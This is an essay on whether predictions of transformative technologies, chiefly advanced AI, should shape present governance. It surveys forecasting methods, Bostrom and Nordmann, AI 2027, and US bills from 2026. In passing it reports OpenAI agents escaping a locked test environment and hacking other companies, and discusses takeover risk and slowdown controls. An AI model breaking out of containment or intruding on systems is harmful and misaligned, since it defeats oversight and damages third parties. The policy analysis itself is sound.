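# Whether forecasts of transformative endpoints should guide present technology governance

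## What a transformative endpoint is, and what it means to govern by a forecast of one

A transformative endpoint is a predicted end state in which a technology has changed the human condition or the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People have predicted such endpoints for machines that assemble goods atom by atom, medicine that postpones death indefinitely, and artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human ability. Scholars and officials disagree about whether governments should act on these predictions. The main alternative is near-term governance, which uses rules, institutions and public deliberation to address a technology's present and emerging effects.

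In early December 2026, the United States Congress faced this choice in three proposals for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up tests for advanced AI, and would let the government block models it judged dangerous. The experts whom legislators might consult disagree about what kind of technology they would be regulating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts opinion into three camps. One regards today's AI as overhyped and likely to disappoint. Another expects it to spread through the economy over decades, as steam and electricity did. The third thinks it plausible that systems far more capable than people, and perhaps beyond their control, will arrive within years.

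The disagreement extends to the details of legislation. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three proposals, would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI, but a legislator who expects the change to take decades would consider it quick.

### Forty years of endpoint predictions

Modern predictions of this kind begin with the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular "assemblers" (nobody has built one) that would make almost anything from individual atoms. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. In 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew on predictions like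 these to argue in *Wired* magazine that scientists should give up the most dangerous lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

Governments were by then making large promises of their own. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, cites a US National Cancer Institute brochure that envisaged a cure for cancer by 2015, and other writers who foresaw a new industrial revolution or a new renaissance. Some expected technology to enhance human memory and thought. Public bodies paid philosophers and social scientists to study the ethics of these prospects. Nordmann observes that this put the researchers in the odd position of deliberating about a future that their commissioners presented as inevitable.

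AI has since become the main subject. The *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, written for a conference of economists, says that leading laboratories and researchers are converging on the prediction that AI may match or exceed human cognitive abilities in virtually all domains within the coming decade. The technology is also no longer hypothetical. As of December 2026, AI agents, which take many steps towards a goal on their own, often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures that had gone unproved for generations, and it writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. But a system may still succeed at one task and fail at another that seems no harder to a person.

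### Telling an endpoint from a smaller forecast

A forecast, strictly speaking, is a statement about the future precise enough to be checked, ideally with a date and a probability. Most forecasts are incremental, such as next year's price of a solar panel or the score the best AI model will reach on a coding test by June. Anyone can soon look up the answer, and a person who makes many such forecasts builds a track record.

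Endpoints are harder to define. The most widely used definition for AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Holden Karnofsky (2016), then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. It defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or greater. Because this leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added more detailed tests. AI would qualify if it could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. It would also qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that went on to transform the world. A system could pass even if it did not resemble a human mind and lacked many human abilities.

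These tests concern what a system can do, whereas the definition concerns what happens to the world. Karnofsky conceded that neither strictly implies the other. Diffusion links the two, as a technology spreads from a working capability into everyday use. People who expect change in years and people who expect it over decades disagree in large part about how long diffusion takes. Someone who forecasts "transformative AI by 2036" without saying whether they mean the capability or its effect on the world leaves unclear whether the date allows for diffusion, the most disputed part.

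In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to write an endpoint into law with a bill that would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill defines this as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that is capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An official enforcing the ban could not reasonably wait until a system met the second condition, and would have to judge from weaker systems what the next one might do. Every decision under the ban would therefore rest on a forecast. The meaning of the term is also unsettled. A day before the bill appeared, President Trump told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", and under that usage the term would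 no longer refer to an endpoint.

### The forms a forecast takes

People state their expectations about endpoints in several forms, and the forms support different conclusions.

The simplest forecast is a date, though a date means little without a probability attached. A 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers by which years they saw a 10, a 50 and a 90 per cent chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For the 10 per cent mark, the median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky drew on this survey and thought it the best available, but he still distrusted it because the respondents had mostly answered off the cuff.

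A probability forecast fixes the period first, then estimates the chance that the event will happen within it. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10 per cent and called that figure moderately robust, but was much more confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1 per cent or more. Giving both numbers is unusual and useful because it separates how likely the event seems from how much the estimate might change.

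A trend extrapolation projects a measured quantity into the future. For instance, researchers had tried to estimate when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain. Karnofsky thought this might already have happened by 2016, and that it revealed very little about what AI could do. The trend may well continue as projected, but inferring a transformative endpoint from it is usually the doubtful step.

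Other forecasts are conditional. A much-discussed one holds that if AI systems come to do the research that produces new AI systems, progress will speed up, perhaps explosively. A person can accept this without assigning any particular probability to AI systems doing that research. Problems start when people forget the condition and debate the ethics of a merely possible technology as though it were on its way. Nordmann calls debate of this kind speculative ethics.

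A scenario, finally, is a detailed story of a possible future, meant to help people prepare and not necessarily the most likely outcome. *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) describes one set in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030, in which new techniques in molecular medicine change both medical experiments on people and the moral rules for them. Such detail helps readers think, but it also makes the story less probable, because each added event must also happen for the story to come true.

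A perfect prediction of a fixed future would be useless for guiding policy because nobody could change the outcome, a point Nordmann takes from the technology-assessment researcher Armin Grunwald. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy instead wants people to form an image of the future repulsive and credible enough to make them act to prevent it. But a warning that succeeds in this way looks false afterwards. Its author can reply that the forecast was conditional on nobody acting, which may be correct, but no one can check this once people have acted.

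### Reference classes and scoring rules

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases that gives them a starting probability for a new one. Their choice of class can determine the forecast. The Federation of American Scientists points out that people who expect disappointment compare AI with cryptocurrencies and with earlier AI booms that collapsed, those who expect gradual change compare it with electricity, and those who expect something more drastic compare it with biological evolution and pandemics.

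Calculating the probability of an unprecedented event still requires starting assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula, estimates the chance of an event from a run of trials in which it has not yet occurred. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). If each of the 64 years of AI research from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failed attempt at human-level AI, the chance of success in the following 16 years is 16/81, or about 20 per cent. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) found severe problems with using the rule this way and instead chose starting assumptions from the history of other technologies. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of success by 2036 was about 8 per cent, and other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1 to 18 per cent.

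Scoring rules measure how closely probabilities matched what happened. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) over all the questions a forecaster answered. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70 per cent to an event that happens and 20 per cent to one that does not scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, an average of 0.065. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

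A single endpoint provides little evidence for comparing forecasters by their Brier scores. Suppose one person puts a 10 per cent chance on transformative AI by 2036 and another puts 1 per cent. If it fails to arrive, they score 0.01 and 0.0001, a difference too small to show which of them understood the matter better. If it does arrive, they score 0.81 and 0.98. The logarithmic score would separate them further in that case, because it penalises a forecaster more steeply for giving a low probability to something that then happens, but the comparison would still rest on a single event. Anyone deciding in 2026 how far to trust these forecasters has to look at their record on other questions and assume that skill at those carries over.

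### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for better evidence can make a technology harder to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made this argument in 1980, and *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets it out. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to know what to change. By the time the harms are plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Everybody now knows about these harms, but whole economies have grown up around the car.

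Collingridge gave up on prediction and recommended decisions that are cheap to reverse, so that a society can find its mistakes quickly and correct them. Croy objected that reversibility costs money, and a government cannot tell how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be. No one in 1908 could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring exhaust fumes. Keeping options open therefore also requires a forecast, although a rougher one is enough.

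The dilemma is often milder in practice. A law-review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. An unfamiliar industrial process, for example, still burns fuel and emits pollutants that chemists understand. Brey similarly observes that nuclear power was bound to leave radioactive waste whatever form the reactors took. Regulators did catch up with car pollution, though only after they had let millions of dirty cars onto the road. The law-review article cautions that catching up later works only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. It also lists diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, a description that fits general-purpose AI fairly well. Much of the argument over acting early is about whether AI's worst harms would leave time to catch up.

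### What a forecast might guide

"Acting on a forecast" can mean three different things, and people who agree about one may disagree about the others.

A forecast can direct attention by influencing which subjects get hearings, research money and officials' time. Karnofsky used the 10 per cent estimate this way in 2016, as a reason for a funder to make AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky wrote that without the estimate, AI risk would probably have stayed on the list but ranked lower. Misplaced attention leaves less for other problems, but a legislature can redirect it within months.

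A forecast can also determine how strict rules are. The proposals before Congress differ widely in strictness. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, the MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would let regulators limit how fast a developer's systems grow in capability. Hashim and colleagues read that last power as enough to ban fully automated AI research. The main purpose of such a ban would be to prevent runaway self-improvement. The Sanders–Casar ban goes further still. Strict rules burden identifiable people immediately, but their justification may not be visible for years.

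The remaining use of forecasts is to decide what capacity a government builds, such as staff who understand the technology, laboratories that can test it, and channels through which companies report accidents. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists judges that people in every camp could support better measurement and more expert agencies, though for different reasons. Such capacity would be of some use under most forecasts, but how much to build and how quickly still depends on which forecast one believes.

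Five positions on the question have serious defenders:

- Governments should act now on a credible chance of an endpoint, while they can still steer the technology.
- Treating a possible future as settled is a mistake, and it draws concern away from technologies and harms that already exist.
- Researchers and the public should explore many plausible futures together, without predicting which will come, and shape the technology through working institutions as it develops.
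- Ordinary policymaking will do for AI as it did for earlier technologies, provided that society builds resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it whatever its source.
- Governments should first build the ability to understand and respond, and choose their rules when they know more.

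## The case for acting now on predicted endpoints

People who want governments to act now on a predicted endpoint usually argue that the outcome may be enormous and, if it is bad, may be impossible to undo. They add that safeguards take years to build and that early action can change what happens. They conclude that governments must act on a probability, because proof may come too late to be useful.

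The argument works only if all four premises are true, and some are better supported than others. It can work even if the endpoint is unlikely and nobody knows when it would arrive.

### From size and irreversibility to early action

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) is the best-known academic statement of this argument. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently destroy most of its potential. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the difference between the first two is the biggest. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was far bigger, because extinction also rules out every later generation. Readers who give no weight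 to unborn people can reject Parfit's view and still accept that the stakes are very large, because extinction would kill eight billion people.

Irreversibility is a stronger reason to act now than scale or speed. Governments normally let a new technology cause some harm, study the harm and then write rules, as they did with car exhaust. Bostrom calls this the reactive approach and points out that it cannot work when nobody gets a chance to learn from the first failure. Extinction or a permanent loss of human control would remove that chance, but a change that is merely very large is much less likely to. If AI took half the jobs in a country within five years, millions of people would suffer, but the legislature could still respond. According to the law firm CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates urged governments in July 2026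 to prepare immediately for a change that could exceed the Industrial Revolution and come far more quickly. Scale and speed are good reasons to prepare, but they do not by themselves show that the damage would be permanent.

The case for acting now depends partly on lead time. Suppose a safeguard takes T years to build, and convincing evidence of the danger will appear W years before the endpoint. Waiting for the evidence is safe only if W is at least as long as T. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* essay that called for giving up some lines of research, Joy (2000) argued in effect that W might be close to zero. Robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines could copy themselves, so a single accident could multiply, and the final step to self-replication might come as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal had. Joy also thought T was long, because enforcing a ban would require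 inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and inside commercial laboratories.

As evidence that early action works, Joy cited the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to abandon biological weapons, which were very hard to create but would then have been easy for others to copy. The precedent is real, but biological weapons were an easier case because, as Joy conceded, the new technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy, the philosopher Max More called relinquishment unrealistic. Joy also judged that the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not come in that time. A government that had followed Joy's advice would have spent those two decades restricting research to guard against it.

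For AI, the lead time depends on which safeguard a government wants. The AI Futures Project judges in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the United States could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, although preparing would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. A crude pause therefore needs little lead time. Training independent inspectors or negotiating a treaty takes much longer, so the argument for starting early is strongest for measures like these. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers ask anyone proposing a measure what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect it to arrive before the chance to act has passed.

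### Calculating what a safeguard is worth

The usual way to turn the stakes into a decision is an expected-value calculation. A measure that lowers the probability of a loss L by d is worth its cost c if d × L is greater than c. Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk of losing all 8 billion people now alive by 0.01 percentage points, say from 5 per cent to 4.99 per cent. Then d is 0.0001, and the programme saves 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 lives in expectation. American agencies assessing regulations commonly value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million a life, the programme would be worth up to $8 trillion. If a government counted only the roughly 340 million people in the United States, the programme would still save 34,000 lives in expectation and be worth up to $340 billion.

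Bostrom counts future people as well. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are still to come. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. Critics object that reasoning from such figures is a new version of Pascal's wager, in which a large enough prize justifies anything.

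Most people who argue for acting now on AI do not need such small probabilities. The AI Futures Project, for illustration, supposes a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed and about 40 per cent under strict regulation, so d is 0.35. A critic of that calculation has to dispute the probabilities, because the conclusion would hold even if only the present generation counted.

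Bostrom gives a separate reason to distrust very low estimates, which is that the analysis behind them may be wrong. Joy recounts that before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated a chance of about three in a million that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere and destroy the world. If there was a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake in the calculation, and a 1 per cent chance of destruction given such a mistake, the overall risk was about one in ten thousand, more than thirty times the calculated figure. Nearly all of that risk came from the possibility of a mistake. The same correction lowers very high estimates, since alarming analyses contain mistakes too.

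The hardest number to obtain is d. Forecasters at least attempt the probability of a catastrophe, but nobody has measured how much a particular law would change it, and the law could raise it. A very large L therefore makes the decision important without settling whether to pass the law. Suppose a slowdown has an even chance of lowering the risk by 0.03 percentage points, because developers gain time for safety work, and an even chance of raising it by 0.01 points, because a less careful rival takes the lead. On average it lowers the risk by 0.01 points, as in the example above. If the possible increase were 0.05 points instead, the slowdown would on average raise the risk by 0.01 points, which is 800,000 expected deaths under the formula.

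Bostrom proposed that people acting out of impartial concern for humanity should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue against this rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They accept for the sake of argument that the long-term future matters most, but conclude that many other ways of improving it rival preventing catastrophe in expected value.

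### How two AI forecasts were built

Two widely read forecasts put dates on the general argument. One was *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms contributed about as much again, for a combined increase of roughly tenfold a year. To this Aschenbrenner added gains from turning chatbots into agents that could use tools and work for longer. He compared OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschool child in ability, and GPT-4, released four years later, to a clever secondary-school pupil. He argued that another jump of that size by 2027 could plausibly produce AI able to do the work of an AI researcher. Hundreds of millions of copies might then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or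 less.

Researchers had measured the growth in computing power, but the predicted date depended on the gaps in ability between a preschooler, a schoolchild and a researcher, which nobody had measured.

Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to treat AI as a matter of national security by protecting the laboratories from Chinese spies, ensuring that the largest computing clusters were built in America or allied democracies, and keeping a lead large enough to give some of it up for safety work. He predicted in the essays that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all human intellectual work. He also argued that a start-up should not develop superintelligence. He later founded an investment firm named after the essays.

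*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores to the end of 2026. After that, it assumes that AI systems doing AI research will steepen those trends, and it expresses the effect as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In the scenario, a fictional American company reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and about 3 in January 2027. The milestones Kokotajlo sketched for The Star's columnist (*This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, 2025) start with a superhuman programmer in early 2027 and end with superintelligence.

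The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time, then threw away the first complete version and started again. It ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that they wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, which is a more modest aim than the title suggests. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. By the time they wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with two of their critics, those medians had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen.

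*AI 2027* was presented as an attempt at accuracy, "not a recommendation or exhortation." But it has two endings, one in which the AI race continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows, and a reader could easily take the difference between them as policy advice. Vice President Vance read it, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reports that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

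The AI Futures Project gave its advice in July 2026 in a second scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for a deal among the major powers and a "verified slowdown", with several companies in several countries gradually building more capable systems.

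A month later the group set out what the United States could do alone. The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder version would reserve 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Alternatively, companies could be limited to doing AI research with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious option is a cap on risk, for example a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would judge the risk. The group admits that this cap is enormously high, comparing it with the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, but thinks even 1 per cent might be extremely hard to achieve.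 It also warns that the assessments would be subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

### What the forecasters expect now

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives the group's latest forecasts for a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's preferred method starts from how much AI already speeds up those engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that they work twice as fast with AI, that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to working 20 times as fast. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028.

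The starting figure is uncertain. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at a factor of about 4. A study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR judged too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the milestone by only about a year. The doubling time matters more, because changing it from five months to ten delays the milestone to early 2030.

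Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August forecasts were slightly earlier still, although the forecasters estimated that events were moving at only 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. They also clarified that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government deciding whether to intervene needs this kind of forecast because it describes what would happen without intervention.

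### Who makes the case in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the leaders of the AI laboratories were making parts of this argument themselves. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that it might be necessary to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

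A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) names Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among the signatories. The signatories' argument rests almost entirely on lead time, since they want work on the tools to start now but leave open whether anyone should use them. They know more about unreleased systems than outsiders do, but they also have money at stake. It is hard to say which way that pushes them, because a slowdown would reduce their employers' sales, while talk of AI's enormous power attracts investors.

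Campaigners for a halt to superintelligence development want the decision made now. A public statement in October 2025 called for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The Sanders–Casar bill would make such a ban permanent.

In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That month, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Neither binds any government, but both show that the argument has spread well beyond the American laboratories.

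### One endpoint, opposite policies

People who agree about the endpoint have proposed different policies. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes that passage and examines how to make such a project safe if the government takes control of development. It also notes that private companies may be unable to protect their models from foreign states without official help. Aschenbrenner wanted to race and expected the state to take charge, while the AI Futures Project wants to slow development and Sanders wants to stop it.

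Some have tried to combine two of these positions. In testimony to Congress, Beall (2025) distinguished a familiar race with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage from an unprecedented race towards superintelligence. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall concluded: "We must dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second." That is difficult when the same companies, chips and models are involved in both races.

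A sceptic can fairly object that a forecast compatible with stopping, racing and nationalising does not help a government choose among them, and that officials will use it to justify whatever they already wanted. Bostrom saw part of this danger in 2013, warning that talk of speculative risks could serve as an excuse for aggression, oppressive security agencies or restrictions on civil liberties, and that clumsy attempts at foresight could leave the world in more danger.

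Defenders of early action reply that a forecast establishes how urgent the matter is, but that the choice of policy depends on values and on beliefs about cause and effect. They agree that L is huge but disagree about whether a given measure makes d positive or negative. Many who favour racing believe that an American slowdown would hand the lead to China. The AI Futures Project believes it would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to steal or to train their own models on. Values matter too, since someone who fears domination by an authoritarian state nearly as much as extinction will accept a higher risk of accidents to prevent that domination. Amodei, who signed the pacing statement, has also warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States, as Willison (2026) noted.

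The reply is correct but incomplete. Two doctors can agree that a patient will die within a year without treatment and still disagree about whether to operate. But doctors can look up how earlier patients fared, while governments have no past outcomes to consult, because none has ever slowed or won a race to superintelligence. Urgency is therefore only part of the case for any particular law. It also affects the choice of policy, because a short deadline favours measures that can be taken quickly, and the people best placed to act quickly are presidents, security agencies and the laboratories themselves.

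Some of the disputed beliefs can be tested before the endpoint arrives. Researchers can study how far Chinese models depend on American ones, and inspectors can try to find out what a company is using its computing power for. Responding to the pacing statement in August 2026, the think tank IFP recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, and that Congress make sure companies could build data centres in America. A country that did both would be better prepared either to slow down or to race.

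## The case against treating a possible future as settled

An expected-value argument for early action states its uncertainty as a probability, which critics can dispute. In many debates about future technology, people lose sight of the uncertainty before anyone estimates it. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, gives the fullest account of how this happens. Nordmann objected to debates about unlimited lifespans, thought-reading machines and new senses, which would all require breakthroughs that nobody had made, but not to debates about glasses, cosmetic surgery or Viagra, which people could already use.

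### How an "if" turns into a "then"

An if-and-then statement starts with a technology that might exist one day and ends with a problem that needs attention now. In one of Nordmann's examples, if machine intelligence gives machines ever greater agency, lawmakers need to change criminal codes to hold machines responsible. Starting that work now makes sense only if machines are reasonably likely to gain such agency, but in the statement that is only a supposition. Nordmann calls this slip from a supposition to a present need "foreshortening the conditional".

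The clearest case is life extension, where the argument moves in stages:

1. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann accepts this as a legitimate question. Asking it commits nobody to believing that the treatment will exist.
2. Science may make it possible to extend life indefinitely. An imagined treatment has now become a goal that researchers are supposedly approaching.
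3. Anyone who objects to the research is therefore failing to help dying people whom it could save.
4. Anyone who merely doubts that the research will succeed in time is complicit in murder as well.

The argument begins with the wrong of withholding an existing treatment from a person who needs it. By the end, no treatment exists, and the argument no longer accounts for how likely research is to produce one. Someone who says the chance is tiny is making a factual claim about biology, but is accused of a moral failing for making it.

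Nordmann probably overstated how far anybody had taken this. He quotes the life-extension campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing, but that is some way short of calling sceptics accomplices to murder. A supporter of the research can also argue for it without treating success as certain. Diseases of ageing kill very roughly 40 million people a year, so a programme with a 1-in-1,000 chance of bringing a cure forward by one year would save about 40,000 lives in expectation. A critic can dispute that probability, which the foreshortened argument omits, and reply that the real chance is one in a billion, in which case the programme would be expected to save nobody.

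### Foresight that rests on credulity

Nordmann makes three arguments against this kind of reasoning. One is that the supposed foresight depends on people believing claims they have not examined. He cites a 2006 *Guardian* article which predicted that within 30 years people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. The article denied that this was far-fetched, on the grounds that other scenarios went further. Nordmann points out that it was written without consulting cognitive scientists or medical researchers.

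Trend lines can have the same effect. According to the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain–computer interfaces, paralysed patients could send 40 bits a minute to a computer, about five letters, up from 2 bits in 2002, and at a similar rate of progress might communicate at close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. But two measurements can support almost any forecast. If the speed had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, patients would have reached 150 words a minute, a normal conversational pace, by about 2013, whereas if it had kept rising by 38 bits every four years, they would have managed roughly four words a minute in 2020. Nordmann also raised a deeper objection, that spelling out letters through effort and concentration is a different task from transmitting a thought, so progress at one need not lead to the other.

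Nordmann also accused some writers of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false." Nordmann replied that people who want society to prepare for something should supply the evidence for it, as climate scientists do. He compared Bostrom's reasoning to that of creationists who demand equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. The comparison is unfair, because Bostrom claimed only that confidently ruling something out requires evidence too. But Nordmann was right that not knowing which of two outcomes will happen does not make them equally likely.

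Nordmann wanted somebody to investigate the "if". According to *Against nanoethics*, a physicist's account of a meeting with him, he proposed that historians and statisticians examine the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that technology advances exponentially, that an academy of science report on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and that scientists say publicly which physically possible technologies engineers could actually build. These are requests for better forecasting, and many people who favour early action would support them.

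### Concern as a scarce resource

Nordmann's second argument would apply even if the speculation were careful. He argued that ethical concern is limited, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less for developments already under way. Ethicists were debating machines that read thoughts while surgeons were implanting electrodes to stimulate the brain. Deep-brain stimulation relieves tremor and severe depression, but it can also alter mood. Nordmann thought this deserved attention first, along with new materials and the radio tags that companies were beginning to use to track objects.

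Two years later he developed the point with the technology scholar Arie Rip in *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009). In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology lagged behind the science. Nordmann and Rip reported that by 2009 the field had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. They argued that a new gap had opened because much of this work had got far ahead of the science, and they attributed this partly to incentives. When ethicists debate a technology's consequences, they make its promises look more credible, so its most visionary promoters are often the first to ask for an ethical debate.

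The editors of a nanoethics book had defended speculation, arguing that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores what else the same people could have studied. Ethicists worried that new diagnostic chips would reveal diseases nobody could treat, but paid little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals. They also had not asked whether the chips would reveal much, since more data does not improve a diagnosis until researchers know what causes the disease.

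Nordmann and Rip recommended that ethicists examine the quality of promises before debating their consequences, and study particular nanotechnologies, such as antibacterial surfaces or smaller semiconductors, instead of a single coming revolution. They also warned that fear of the most futuristic visions could turn people against unrelated, ordinary research.

### Questions about beings unlike us

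Nordmann holds that people cannot meaningfully ask whether radically enhanced humans would be better off, because nobody has a standpoint from which to judge. Anyone who appeals to a fixed human nature has to explain why humans have already changed so much. Present-day values may mean nothing to enhanced humans, and imposing those values on them would be paternalistic. Leaving everything to their choices would avoid paternalism but would mean giving up on ethical judgement.

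Nordmann thinks people have trouble saying what a better humanity would be like, so they usually treat a person as a machine with separate parts to upgrade. They ask whether humans could live longer, jump further or sleep less, because each has an obvious scale. On the harder question, Nordmann asks whether the world would improve if more people resembled Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and wonders whether a crowd of them would start beating one another up.

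This argument is weaker than the other two as a guide to policy because it covers only some endpoints. A person today may be unable to judge a life with senses that no human has, but can easily judge losing a job or dying because of a machine. Most warnings about AI concern harm to people much like those now alive. The argument has more force against promises of a posthuman paradise and against any policy that accepts serious risks now to reach one.

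### Why Nordmann exempts climate warnings

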